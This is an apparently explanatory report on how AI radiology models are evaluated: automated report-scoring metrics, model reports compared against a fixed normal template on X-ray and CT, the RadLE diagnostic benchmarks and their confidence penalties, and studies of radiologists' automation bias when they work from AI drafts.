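Grading reports by hand takes a lot of expert time. The Seoul comparison alone needed about 8,600 ratings, so researchers who want to compare many models on thousands of examinations use automated scoring, usually with the radiologist's report on each patient as the reference.

A large 2026 study compared ten models on X-rays and 13 on CT with a fixed report stating that everything is normal. A few of the X-ray models produced reports with fewer important errors than the fixed one, but almost none of the CT models did. The reliability of this result depends on how the software counts errors.

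### Words, labels and error counts

The oldest scores measure word overlap. BLEU, one of them, counts how many short runs of words in the model's report also appear in the reference. *ReXrank* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a public leaderboard that uses a version based on pairs of neighbouring words. If the reference is "There is a pneumothorax on the left side" and a model writes "There is no pneumothorax on the left side", five of the seven word pairs match, even though the model's sentence wrongly rules out a finding that may need urgent treatment. "Left pneumothorax" would be correct, but its only word pair doesn't match.

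Label matching avoids that mistake. The program CheXbert labels each report for 14 findings, and the score compares the two sets of labels. "Left pneumothorax" now gets full marks, but so does "right pneumothorax", because the labels leave out side, size and position. RadGraph-F1 compares the medical terms in the two reports and the links between them. RadCliQ, the leaderboard's default score, combines word overlap, labels and RadGraph into one number.

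More recent scores use a large language model to evaluate reports. For GREEN, one of the best known, the model compares the two reports, counts the clinically significant errors and explains each one.

On CT, the model that detects less can score higher on word overlap. Lee, Janizek and Hong (2026), in *Closing the Perception–Report Gap in Chest CT Reporting through Autoregressive Finding Decisions*, trained versions of one model on the same chest scans. One version wrote its report directly, and another first answered yes or no for each of 18 findings. The team measured detection with F1, the harmonic mean of recall (sensitivity) and precision (positive predictive value), which is high only when both are high. The direct version had the better BLEU score, 0.279 against 0.237, but its average F1 was 0.39, against 0.63 for the version that answered the questions first.

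### Whose report counts as correct

Two radiologists can see the same things on a film and write very different reports, as the five-word reports in Seoul showed. Jeong, Li and colleagues (*Reporting Practice Matters*, 2026) measured how much this affects a model's score. They used OpenAI's o3 model to rewrite reference reports in 12 ways, such as condensing the normal findings, without changing the medical content. Radiologists compared 480 rewritten reports with the originals and found only six with a difference that could change a clinical decision.

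The team then scored nine X-ray models against both sets of references. On MIMIC-CXR, a large collection from a Boston hospital, RadCliQ ranked Libra first and CheXOne third. Against references with condensed normal findings, CheXOne rose to first and Libra dropped to second, although the models' reports were the same. Across the 12 kinds of rewriting, CheXOne was significantly ahead of Libra in six, Libra was ahead in two, and the other four were ties.

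Vocabulary explains some of these shifts. One kind of rewriting merged separate remarks about the heart and the centre of the chest into a single phrase containing the word "cardiomediastinal". MedVersa, one of the models in the Seoul study, used that word in 59.6% of its reports on one collection, and its RadCliQ score improved, while MedGemma used it in 0.7% and its score got worse.

Language-model judges such as GREEN have the problem too. In one case, a model missed an old scar-like spot in the lung but correctly reported that the lining of the lungs was normal. GREEN scored the report 0.833 against the original reference, but 0 against a clinically equivalent reference that summarized the normal findings more briefly.

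CRIMSON, another language-model score, was the most stable in the study, partly because it considers only abnormal findings. But this means it can't penalise a report for omitting "no pulmonary embolism" when the doctor ordered the scan to look for one.

### How RadMatch counts errors

Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026), in *RadMatch*, built a score that considers normal findings too and keeps a record of every decision, so that a radiologist can check it. Most of the team works at Raidium, a company in Paris. RadMatch uses an open language model from Google, Gemma 4 31B, as its judge and works in four steps:

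1. **Extract.** The judge splits each report into single findings, such as "small left pleural effusion" or "no pneumothorax", and rates each as critical, urgent, notable or routine. The rating depends on the doctor's question. "No pulmonary embolism" is critical if the doctor suspected a blood clot in the lungs, and routine if nobody was asking.
2. **Match.** The judge pairs findings that concern the same abnormality in the same organ, even if the reports disagree about it. "Pulmonary edema" and "no pulmonary edema" form one pair, so the disagreement counts as one error instead of a miss plus an invention.
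3. **Grade.** Fixed rules and the judge compare each pair on ten attributes, including side, location, severity, size and change over time. A difference that would change the patient's care makes the pair an error. A smaller one leaves it partly right.
4. **Count.** RadMatch adds up the findings that the model missed or got wrong and the abnormal findings that it added without support. Errors on routine findings don't count towards the main score.

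The paper illustrates this with a scan for suspected pulmonary embolism:

| Radiologist's report | Model's report | Verdict | Significant error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pulmonary embolism | Not mentioned | Missing, critical | Yes |
| Moderate fluid in the lungs (edema) | No edema | Contradicted, urgent | Yes |
| Not mentioned | Pneumonia in the right lung | Unsupported, urgent | Yes |
| Moderate effusions on both sides | Small right and moderate left effusions | Partly right | No |
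| Mildly enlarged heart | Mildly enlarged heart | Correct | No |
| Stable wear in the spine | Worsening wear in the spine | Wrong, but routine | No |

This report has three significant errors. A label-based score would catch some of them, but it would give the edema and the spine equal weight if both were on its list.

### How well the count agrees with radiologists

To test the score, the team used Kendall's tau to compare its error counts with radiologists' counts on the same reports. Tau is the share of report pairs where both counts agree on which report has more errors, minus the share where they put the two reports in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.45 means agreement on roughly 72% of pairs, and 0.79 means agreement on about 90%.

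The three existing test sets with radiologists' error counts all used chest X-rays, so the team built one for CT, MetricEval-BodyCT. They took 100 reports on chest and abdominal scans and had a language model write three altered copies of each, with up to seven planted errors per copy. Two radiologists then checked each copy against the original without knowing which errors were planted.

| Test set and errors counted | RadMatch | Best earlier score | Between radiologists |
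|---|---|---|---|
| ReXVal, X-ray, all errors | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| RadEvalExpert, X-ray, significant errors | 0.52 | 0.23 | Not given |
| RadPref, X-ray, significant errors | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| MetricEval-BodyCT, significant errors | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| MetricEval-BodyCT, all errors | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.69 |

RadMatch did better than every earlier score, but some of these comparisons were easier to win than they look. On ReXVal, counting the words in each report reached 0.59. On CT, RadMatch matched the radiologists on significant errors largely because the radiologists agreed so little with each other. They agreed much more about which errors existed than about which were significant. The team had meant every planted error to be significant, but the radiologists rated only 29% of the errors they found as significant.

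The same judge did about as well on most of the tests when the team simply asked it how many significant errors a report had, so the elaborate procedure doesn't explain the agreement. RadMatch's advantage is that people can trace each error in the total to a particular finding and see why a model scored badly.

Three radiologists also reviewed RadMatch's decisions on 60 real cases, most of them with model-written reports. They accepted 98.5% of its matches and 93.6% of the errors it counted, though they could see each decision before judging it, which probably raised these figures. RadMatch was again weakest at judging significance. Of the 100 errors it rated significant, the radiologists kept 75, downgraded 21 and rejected four. They also upgraded ten other errors to significant and added three that RadMatch had missed, for a corrected total of 88. RadMatch therefore overstated the number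 of significant errors by about 14%. Of the 25 errors that the radiologists downgraded or rejected, 18 were on abdominal CT.

### A report written without looking

An error count means little without a baseline, since two errors per report would be good for patients with ten findings each but bad for patients with one. Corbière and colleagues therefore scored a normal template, a fixed report stating that everything is normal, on the same patients. For MIMIC-CXR, they used the most common normal wording in the training reports, which appeared word for word in 1,136 of them.

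Suppose a patient has five significant findings. The fixed normal report misses all five, so it has five errors. A model's report includes two of them, misses the other three and adds three false ones, so it has six errors. The doctor learns more about the patient from the model's report but has more errors to correct.

In general, a model beats the template only if more than half of the significant findings it reports are correct. Real templates deviate slightly from this rule, because a sentence describing a normal finding can contradict the radiologist's report or correctly answer the doctor's question.

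The team ran the test on three collections of chest X-rays and four of CT scans. The table shows the average number of significant errors per report, and recall here means the share of the radiologist's significant findings that a model reported without a major error:

| Collection | Examinations | Template's errors | Lowest model's errors | Models that beat the template | Highest recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
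| MIMIC-CXR, X-ray | 2,347 | 2.53 | 2.08 | 3 of 10 | 49% |
| IU-Xray, X-ray | 590 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0 of 10 | 60% |
| CheXpert Plus, X-ray | 62 | 2.98 | 2.19 | 3 of 10 | 48% |
| CT-RATE, chest CT | 1,549 | 2.11 | 1.67 | 2 of 11 | 38% |
| CTRG-Chest, chest CT | 362 | 2.39 | 2.63 | 0 of 10 | 19% |
| Merlin-CT, abdominal CT | 5,125 | 5.34 | 5.38 | 0 of 10 | 25% |
| AMOS-MM, abdominal and pelvic CT | 399 | 2.41 | 2.79 | 0 of 10 | 17% |

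Here, a model "beats" the fixed normal report only if its lead is statistically significant, so the best model on IU-Xray doesn't count. Most X-rays in that collection are normal, so the fixed report was nearly right to begin with.

### X-ray models ahead of the template

The three models that beat the template on MIMIC-CXR were all built for chest X-rays: CheXagent-2 (2.08 errors), CheXOne (2.27) and MAIRA-2 (2.28). MAIRA-2 had the side view and the doctor's reason for the examination, both of which it lacked in Seoul. General medical models did worse, and larger size did not help. The largest MedGemma, with 27 billion parameters, made 3.31 errors, more than any other model, because it wrote wordy reports full of hedged findings that the radiologists' reports didn't support.

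CheXagent-2 had the best result but still averaged 2.08 errors per patient. The radiologists' reports contained an average of 2.9 significant findings per patient, and CheXagent-2 missed or got wrong half of them (1.45). The other 0.63 errors were unsupported findings.

### CT models behind it

On CT, the team tested 41 combinations of model and collection. The model did worse than the template in 38, about as well in one, and better in two. Both of the better results were on CT-RATE, a collection of chest scans, where Nvidia's NV-Reason-CT made 1.67 errors and nnFoundationViT made 1.91, compared with 2.11 for the template.

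Both models that beat the fixed normal report had trained on other scans from the collection they were tested on. Models did worse than the fixed report in all 27 runs on collections they had not trained on, and often did worse even on collections they had trained on. On AMOS-MM, the two versions of a model called HoloCT made over one more error per report than the fixed report, although their training data included 315 of the 399 test scans.

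The models recovered a smaller share of the significant findings on chest CT than on chest X-ray. The number of findings doesn't explain this gap, because the CT reports in CT-RATE had about 2.1 significant findings each, fewer than the 2.9 in the X-ray reports in MIMIC-CXR.

A radiologist may mind an unsupported finding less than a missed one, so Corbière and colleagues also tried giving unsupported findings less weight. Seven of the 41 CT runs beat the template when each unsupported finding counted as half an error, and 13 did when it counted as a quarter. The tendency to overrate significance is therefore unlikely to have caused the overall result, even if it mainly affected unsupported findings, though it could have decided some of the closer comparisons.

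On both chest CT collections, the template scored higher than every model on ROUGE-L, which rewards long sequences of shared words. The template is the same for every scan, so a high ROUGE-L score does not show that a report describes the scan accurately.

### Findings reported out of habit

Some of the unsupported findings came from the models' training data and had little to do with the scan. CT-CHAT, a chest CT model, reported partial lung collapse in 57% of the CT-RATE patients whose radiologist had reported it and in 49% of those whose radiologist had not, so its mention of collapse gave the doctor almost no information. For NV-Reason-CT, the figures were 47% and 11%, so its reports did depend on the scan.

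The model Merlin listed a past hysterectomy in 84% of its reports on the Merlin-CT scans. The figure was 86% among patients whose radiologist had described a prostate, and who were therefore male. Statements about removed organs made up over 90% of Merlin's unsupported findings. Without them, its count of 6.50 errors might have dropped to roughly the template's 5.34.

Other models failed in the opposite direction, writing nearly the same normal report for everyone. Maye-Lasserre, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?*, call this template collapse. They sorted the 18 findings labelled in CT-RATE by how common they were. Four open models reported 19% to 30% of the findings in the most common quarter and 0% to 9% of those in the rarest quarter. The model that reported none of the rarest findings also had the highest ROUGE-L score.

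Two clinicians saw the same pattern in a blind test for *Revisiting LLM Adaptation for 3D CT Report Generation* (2026), in which they rated 100 reports from three versions of a CT model. They gave the baseline version the best marks for language but noticed that it often described the scan as normal.

### Why CT is harder

The first ratings of reports from a model that could read a whole CT scan already suggested a gap. Google's *Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini* (2024) introduced Med-Gemini, a group of medical models, and had radiologists compare its reports with the originals. The table gives the share of Med-Gemini's reports that they rated as good as the original or better, and the share that would have led to the right care:

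| Images | Normal cases: as good or better | Abnormal cases: as good or better | Right care, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, Boston | 57% | 43% | 72% |
| Chest X-rays, India | 96% | 65% | 88% |
| Head and neck CT, United States | 15% | 18% | 53% |

The size of the gap is uncertain, because the CT figures come from 92 head scans that one radiologist graded, and reading a head scan is a different task from reading a chest scan. About half of the reports with the most serious errors missed a finding, and the other half invented one, such as bleeding around the brain. The developer ran the test itself, and the models are now more than two years old.

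One reason for the gap is the size of a CT scan. Google resampled its scans to blocks of 0.7 × 0.7 × 1.4 mm. At that resolution, a scan of a whole chest has around 50 million blocks, and a 6 mm nodule fills about 165 of them. A model has to compress the scan before its language part can use it, and small findings can easily be lost in the compression.

CT reports are also longer and contain more detail to get wrong. Radiologists' reports on Merlin-CT had 5.4 significant findings on average, many with measurements. When NV-Reason-CT correctly picked up a finding whose size the radiologist had given, it stated the size only 13 times out of 1,852. nnFoundationViT stated the size for most such findings, but only 58% of the sizes it gave were right. For a growing nodule or a widened aorta, whether the patient needs treatment can depend on the size.

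CT models also have less data to learn from. CT-RATE, the first large public collection of CT scans with reports, has about 25,700 examinations, compared with nearly 228,000 in the chest X-ray collection MIMIC-CXR. Most findings are absent from any given scan, so normal sentences dominate the training reports. A model can do fairly well in training by repeating those sentences, even if it has learned little about the images. More data alone may not solve this. Google trained Med-Gemini on more than 650,000 CT scans.

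Part of the problem arises when the model writes the report. Lee and colleagues trained a separate detector on the internal image data of their direct version, which had an F1 of 0.39. The detector reached 0.60, so the image data contained information about findings that the reports left out. In one scan, the detector found calcified arteries, lung nodules and a medical device or other material, while the report described a normal examination.

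This gap closed when the model had to answer yes or no for each finding before writing, but only if training also penalised missed findings more heavily. The questions alone made the model more conservative, and it missed more findings. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues separated detection from writing entirely. Their system raised recall on the rarest findings to 63%, but on average only about 40% of the findings it reported were in the radiologists' reports. If its significant findings were no more reliable than that, it would probably do worse than the template. AIRead, the most successful model in Seoul, also detects findings before it writes.

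### When the radiologist's report is wrong or incomplete

RadMatch uses the radiologist's report as the ground truth. If a model correctly reports a nodule that the radiologist overlooked, the nodule counts as an unsupported finding, and the template gets no penalty for missing it. The Seoul study suggests this happens often, since AIRead reported many effusions that CT confirmed but the hospital's radiologists had not mentioned.

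On CTRG-Chest, the best model would tie with the fixed normal report only if 43% of its unsupported findings did not count as errors. On AMOS-MM, the figure is 69%. About half as many would be enough if they were real findings that the radiologist had missed, because each would then also count against the normal report. On Merlin-CT, the figure is only 3%, so the best model there is effectively level with the normal report.

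A score that needs no reference report would avoid the problem, but such scores are still weak. *RadRef* (2026) tested one on 100 chest X-rays, each with one report by a radiologist and one by a model. Two radiologists looked at each image and marked the errors in both reports. The score matched their judgment of which report was better in 63% of cases, or 68.5% in a more robust setting. Guessing would match in about 50%.

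The models also had no earlier images, while the radiologists' reports often described changes since earlier images. Corbière and colleagues found that ignoring these errors would remove at most 0.11 errors per report and change one outcome, putting nnFoundationViT slightly ahead of the template on Merlin-CT.

The choice of models limits the result more. The test covered research models, many of them free to download, and no commercial reporting products. It also left out AIRead, the Mayo Clinic's MAIRA-X and the leading general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. One of the CT models, Jolia, shares several authors with RadMatch, but it scored worse than the template on both collections where the team ran it.

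A model could save or waste a radiologist's time depending on how quickly its errors can be spotted, whether or not it beats the template. Nvidia's developers asked radiologists to report CT scans with and without drafts from NV-Reason-CT. According to *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), the reported average time fell from 26 minutes to 13 with the drafts, but the exercise did not test whether the finished reports were accurate.

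## General-purpose AI models on hard diagnostic cases

The comparison with the fixed normal report left out the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, although anyone with a phone can show them an X-ray. The CRASH Lab, which studies AI in healthcare at Ashoka University in India, surveyed ten radiologists and trainees and found that they widely used such chatbots to discuss difficult cases and get a first reading of an image. The lab then built a test of hard cases, Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE). The reader looks at an image and names one diagnosis, which is a much smaller task than writing a report.

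### The first 50 cases

Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues presented the first version of *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* in September 2025. Radiologists and trainees from several institutions sent in cases, and two experienced radiologists chose 50 of them. The set included X-rays, CT and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which makes cross-sectional pictures with magnets and radio waves. Every case had to have a single clear diagnosis that a reader could reach from the image alone. Their lab keeps the images private so that developers cannot train on them.

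Four qualified radiologists, four trainees and five AI models gave one diagnosis per case. An exact answer earned one point and a partly correct one half a point, so a score of 30% could mean 15 exact answers, or ten exact and ten partly correct. The team put every case to each model three times and averaged the scores. The table shows the two best models:

| Images | Cases | Radiologists | Trainees | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
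|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray | 13 | 89% | 53% | 31% | 22% |
| CT | 24 | 79% | 57% | 22% | 29% |
| MRI | 13 | 98% | 58% | 45% | 35% |
| All, as reported | 50 | 83% | 45% | 30% | 29% |

OpenAI's o3 scored 23%, Grok-4 12% and Claude Opus 4.1 1%. GPT-5 scored lower on CT than on X-rays and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher, but there were too few cases to conclude much from either difference. The confidence interval for GPT-5's X-ray score ran from 14% to 52%.

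Giving GPT-5 more time to reason hardly helped. It scored 25% at the low and medium reasoning settings and 26% at the high one, while the average time per answer rose from 10 seconds to 66. Its errors often began with misinterpreting the image. One patient had a ureterocele, a balloon-like swelling where the tube from the kidney enters the bladder. GPT-5 missed it, reported cysts in two normal kidneys, and diagnosed polycystic kidney disease. On a chest X-ray, it described over-inflated lungs and a narrow heart but called the image normal. It also tended to mistake rare malformations of the blood vessels in the chest for common emergencies such as pneumonia, probably because its training data contained far more examples of the latter.

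The choice of cases helped the radiologists. The two people who assembled the set wanted images that separate novices from experts, and they picked conditions that both had seen in the previous five years and that were clear from the image. Other experts could be expected to recognise most of them. Radiologists would presumably do much worse on hard cases chosen differently, such as films whose original reports turned out to be wrong.

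### Did Gemini 3.0 Pro overtake the trainees?

Two months later, the same group tested Google's new model on the same 50 cases with the same prompt. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported a score of 51% in one run through Google's web interface and an average of 57% across three runs through the programming interface with the model set to reason at length. In one case, Gemini 3.0 Pro correctly diagnosed acute appendicitis, which GPT-5 had misdiagnosed as intussusception, in which one piece of bowel slides inside the next. Gemini located the swollen appendix, described the inflamed fat around it and ruled out several similar conditions.

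The claim that Gemini 3.0 Pro overtook the trainees depends on their reported overall score of 45%, which is inconsistent with the team's other figures. The trainees scored between 53% and 58% on every type of image, and an overall average can't be lower than all of its parts. Weighting the three figures by the number of cases gives 56%. The same calculation gives about 87% for the radiologists instead of the reported 83%, while the models' figures match their reported totals. If the trainees' true score was 56%, Gemini 3.0 Pro had roughly caught up with them but not passed them. Either way, it scored much higher than GPT-5 and much lower than the radiologists.

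### Confidence and "I don't know" in RadLE 2.0

The prompt for the first version included an instruction to leave out any statement of uncertainty. Wrong answers and missing answers both scored zero, so guessing could not lower a model's score. A guess can seriously harm a patient, especially when it looks as certain as a sound diagnosis.

RadLE 2.0, released in mid-2026, penalises such guesses. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, the lab tested 16 models and a panel of radiologists on 200 cases. Models rated their confidence in each diagnosis from 0 to 4 or could answer "I don't know". A correct high-confidence answer earns full points, a wrong one loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero.

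The maximum score is 2,000 points, or 10 per case. If a model detects the ureterocele but diagnoses polycystic kidney disease with full confidence, it loses 10 points. If it answers "I don't know", it loses nothing. A fully confident answer with probability p of being right earns 10p − 10(1 − p) points on average, which is above zero only if p is more than 50%.

Over many cases, this can put a less accurate model ahead. Take two invented models that give every diagnosis with full confidence:

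| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Accuracy | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 120 | 80 | 0 | 60% | 400 |
| Model B | 100 | 20 | 80 | 50% | 800 |

Model B makes 20 fewer correct diagnoses but scores twice as many points, because it makes 60 fewer confident errors.

The radiologists scored 988.7 points, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758, or 77% as many. Different numbers of correct diagnoses can produce the same score. A reader could score about 760 by getting 138 cases right and 62 wrong with full confidence, or by getting 76 right and declining the other 124.

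Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model and came close to the radiologists, so it must have ranked below Claude Fable 5 on the first measure because of how it handled the cases it got wrong. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 came first on a third measure, which combined how reliable a model's own answers were, how many cases it took on, and how well it passed uncertain ones to a specialist. The open-weight models and those built for medicine did much worse. They attempted nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with medium or high confidence. The researchers said that several models would have scored far higher if they had declined more cases.

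Models nearly matched radiologists' accuracy on RadLE 2.0, within a year of trailing them widely on the first version, but a better model can't explain the change. Gemini 3 Pro was already available in November 2025, when it averaged 57% on the first version even with long reasoning, against 83% for the radiologists. The new cases may have suited radiologists less well, or the panel may have been weaker. Radiologists may also have answered "I don't know" more readily than the models did, which lowers accuracy even when it is the sensible answer.

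The scores are also a generation old. The leading models are now Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, which may well be more accurate. It is harder to guess whether they are better at declining to answer, because that ability does not always improve with accuracy. The Decoder notes that Grok 4.5 has more knowledge than its predecessor but gives false answers considerably more often.

A model that reliably declined the cases it would get wrong could be useful to a hospital well before it matched a radiologist on all cases. ChestLink already applies this principle to normal films. A hospital would probably want a harsher penalty for confident errors than RadLE's, which deducts as many points as a correct answer earns. If the deduction were 30 points instead of 10, a fully confident answer would be worth giving only if it had more than a 75% chance of being right. Model A would then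 score −1,200 points and Model B 400.

### A simulated British radiology examination

Harrison.ai, the company behind the Annalise detection tool, has tested its models on a simulation of the examination for the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists (FRCR), which radiologists in Britain take during training. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues) describes the company's latest model for reading images and writing reports. Unlike the chatbots in RadLE, the model specialises in radiology. The company trained it on about 6.5 million imaging examinations. It reads mammograms and X-rays of most parts of the body, but not CT scans.

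Its predecessor, Harrison.Rad 1, took a simulation of the rapid-reporting paper in 2024. That paper has traditionally given candidates 35 minutes to label each of 30 X-rays as normal or name the abnormality. Because some of the X-rays are normal, candidates lose marks for false alarms as well as for misses. Only 40–59% of candidates pass at the first attempt. Harrison.Rad 1 scored 51.4 out of 60, and every other model the company tried scored below half marks.

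To test Harrison.Rad 1.5, the company simulated the examination's short cases. It set the pass mark by the Angoff method, in which experts judge how a barely competent candidate would do on each question. Harrison.Rad 1.5 was the only system that passed. The others tested included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, a preview of Gemini 3 Flash, and the open models MedGemma, CheXagent and CheXOne. The company ran the test itself and chose the competitors, which did not include Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 3 Pro, the models that led RadLE 2.0 on points and on accuracy. No regulator has cleared Harrison.Rad 1.5 for clinical use.

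Outside evaluators have compared Harrison.Rad 1's reports with those of other models and of radiologists. Mall and colleagues cite a study in the *American Journal of Roentgenology* in which every participating radiologist preferred Harrison.Rad 1's reports to those of the other models. Its hallucination rate was 5.7%, compared with 19.3% for MAIRA-2, which had a similar rate in Seoul. They also cite a 2025 evaluation by the American hospital group Mass General Brigham and the American College of Radiology, which collected 2,840 ratings on 117 cases. Reviewers found Harrison.Rad 1's reports clinically acceptable in 65.4% of ratings and radiologists' reports in 79.6%, even though the model had an excellent score on the simulated examination.

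Examiners can usually assume that a human candidate who names the abnormality on 30 films in 35 minutes has spent years in a hospital writing reports, comparing old films and answering other doctors' questions. A model can learn to do well on the exam without that experience, and different questions may be hard for it than for a human candidate.

Evidence from outside radiology suggests that the questions people find hard are not always the ones models find hard. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions* (García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón, 2026) tested 12 configurations of OpenAI and Anthropic models on Spain's 2026 entrance examinations for specialist training. The best configuration answered 94.8% of the questions correctly. Across questions, the share of people who answered correctly correlated at only 0.40 with the share of models that did. The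 researchers would have expected about 0.63 if the models had simply performed like stronger human candidates.

The models' odds of answering correctly were about a third as high on questions with an image as on text-only questions, and about a ninth as high when the researchers withheld the image. At those odds, a model that got 95% of the text-only questions right would get about 86% of the image questions right, and about 68% without seeing the images. Models can evidently answer many image questions from the wording and answer options alone.

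That may be one reason why models have done much better on some radiology questions than on RadLE, which gave no written clues. In August 2025, the month the CRASH Lab ran its first tests, Morton's *LLMs show improvement over a year on RSNA Case of the Day* described research in which the best model matched expert radiologists on teaching cases from the Radiological Society of North America. According to Datta and colleagues, that model was OpenAI's o1, which answered 59% of the exam-style questions correctly. Its successor, o3, scored 23% on RadLE.

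### What a single diagnosis leaves out

In the first version of RadLE, even the CT cases were single images. Someone had already searched each scan and chosen the image that showed the disease, which is much of a radiologist's work on CT. In the essay *Should I have become a radiologist?*, a practising radiologist describes the rest. After thinking of possible diagnoses, the radiologist checks the lymph nodes, bones, liver, spleen and whatever part of the lungs the scan covers for anything that would confirm or refute each one, then goes back to the patient's laboratory results. The decisive finding is often subtle and "hidden in corners of scans". A model could score 100% on RadLE's CT images and still be unable to find a 6 mm nodule in a whole chest scan. The similar scores for X-ray and CT therefore don't show that models read the two equally well.

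Every case in that version also had a diagnosis to find, so models could not lose points for reporting disease in a healthy patient. In Denmark, such false positives were the most common way detection tools did worse than radiologists. RadLE 2.0 penalizes confident wrong diagnoses, but misdiagnosing a sick patient is a different mistake from reporting disease on a normal X-ray.

Because the cases are hard, the scores are a limited guide to performance in everyday work. A model that fails on rare malformations may still be quite good at spotting an ordinary effusion, while one that recognises the malformations may make too many small errors on the ordinary films that make up most of a radiologist's day.

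Asking for one diagnosis can count against a model even when it has identified every abnormality. One patient in the first version had two abnormal connections between bones of the foot. GPT-5 identified both in its reasoning but named only one in its answer, probably because the prompt asked for a single, specific diagnosis. For the invented heart-failure patient, "heart failure" would be a good answer to such a prompt, but it would leave out the nodule, the position of the drain and the answer to her doctors' question.

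## Radiologists reporting from AI drafts of chest X-rays and CT scans

AI software writes a draft report, and a radiologist compares it with the images, corrects it and signs it. A draft that names the invented patient's heart failure but misses her nodule would do less harm this way than if it went straight to her doctors. Cognita, Aidoc and Harrison.ai are all developing report-writing software for this use.

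A study of AI drafts tests the radiologist and the software together, and the pair can do better or worse than the radiologist alone. The radiologist can delete a pneumothorax that the draft reported by mistake, or notice a nodule because the draft mentions it. But the radiologist may leave an error in the report, or search less carefully for findings the draft omits.

Suppose radiologists working alone miss 20% of findings. With a draft, they miss only 5% of the findings it includes, but 40% of those it omits. If the draft includes 80% of the findings, they miss 12% overall (0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40%). If it includes only half, they miss 22.5%, which is more than they would miss without it. With these invented numbers, a draft has to include about 57% of the findings to break even. A hospital therefore needs to know how radiologists respond to good and bad drafts, as well as how often the drafts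 are right.

### How radiologists respond when the AI is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning. Five radiology societies warn in a joint statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, that it can weaken a reader's ability to oversee the software.

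The best measurement of how incorrect AI results affect radiologists reading chest X-rays comes from an experiment with fake AI. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, asked six radiologists in Rhode Island to decide for each of 90 films whether the patient needed a follow-up CT. Half the films showed a lung cancer. The radiologists read all 90 films four times, at least a month apart, the first time without AI. In the other three sessions they believed they were testing commercial programs, but a researcher had chosen every result, making 78 right and 12 wrong. The wrong results labeled four cancers normal and eight healthy films abnormal.

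The team left out one radiologist who had not fully believed the cover story. The other five made these errors on the 12 films:

| What the radiologists saw | Cancers missed when the AI said "normal" | Needless CTs advised when the AI said "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI result | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result, to be kept in the patient's file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result, to be deleted afterwards | 26.7% | 80.5% |
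| AI result, to be kept, with a box around any suspicious area | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The four cancers were easy to find, since the radiologists missed almost none of them without AI. A one-word result from a program they had never used before made them miss up to a third. The percentages are imprecise because each figure for missed cancers comes from only 20 readings, so the 33.0% could plausibly be anything from 21.5% to 46.9%.

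The box seemed to help even though it never appeared on the films of the four cancers that the AI had wrongly called normal. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other films saved the radiologists effort, which they could spend on the films without boxes. But the radiologists always did the session with boxes last, after reading the same films three times, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

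The effect is probably smaller in a hospital than in the experiment, where no patient depended on the answers, the radiologists had no patient history or side view, and an experimenter read each AI result aloud. The experiment also measured only the harm from wrong results. When the AI was right, as it was on 87% of the films, the radiologists did better than they had alone.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a similar experiment on mammograms, which suggests that experience only partly protects readers from wrong AI suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists suggested ratings from a simulated AI. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong, compared with 79.7% and 19.8% for inexperienced readers. The experiment began with ten correct suggestions to win the readers' trust, but 12 of the next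 40 were wrong, a much higher error rate than a hospital would probably tolerate.

Both experiments used a label or a rating, whereas a draft report is a page of confidently worded prose. The review calls it plausible that fluent text makes automation bias worse, but found no study that tested this directly.

Radiologists can also trust software too little. Morton (2022), in *AI improves chest x-ray interpretation in real-world study*, describes an experiment at Massachusetts General Hospital in which a detection tool from Lunit found 82.5% of the lung nodules on its own. Six readers found 56.7% without the tool and 62.9% with it, so they must have rejected many of its correct marks. In the Annalise reader study, assisted radiologists also scored well below the tool alone.

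### Aidoc's First Read study

The largest comparison of reports written with and without drafts, and the only large one to include CT, comes from Aidoc, a company whose software runs in nearly 2,000 hospitals. On November 30, 2026 it released results for First Read, its report-drafting software, and called the study preliminary. According to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026), it covered more than 20,000 chest X-ray and CT cases. Independent specialist radiologists graded each report on a scale adapted from RADPEER, without knowing which reports had started from a draft:

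| Images | Reviewers' verdict | Without First Read | With First Read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | Agreed with the report | 93.9% | 96.2% |
| Chest X-ray | Clinically significant discrepancy | 4.8% | 3.3% |
| CT | Agreed with the report | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| CT | Clinically significant discrepancy | 4.4% | 2.4% |

On chest X-rays, the rate of significant discrepancies was 31% lower with drafts, or 15 fewer per 1,000 reports. On CT it was 45% lower, or 20 fewer per 1,000.

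Neither result is likely to be due to chance. If the cases had split evenly into four groups of 5,000, there would have been 220 significant discrepancies on CT without drafts and 120 with them, and 240 and 165 on X-ray. With groups of that size, however, the difference between the 45% reduction on CT and the 31% reduction on X-ray could easily be due to chance.

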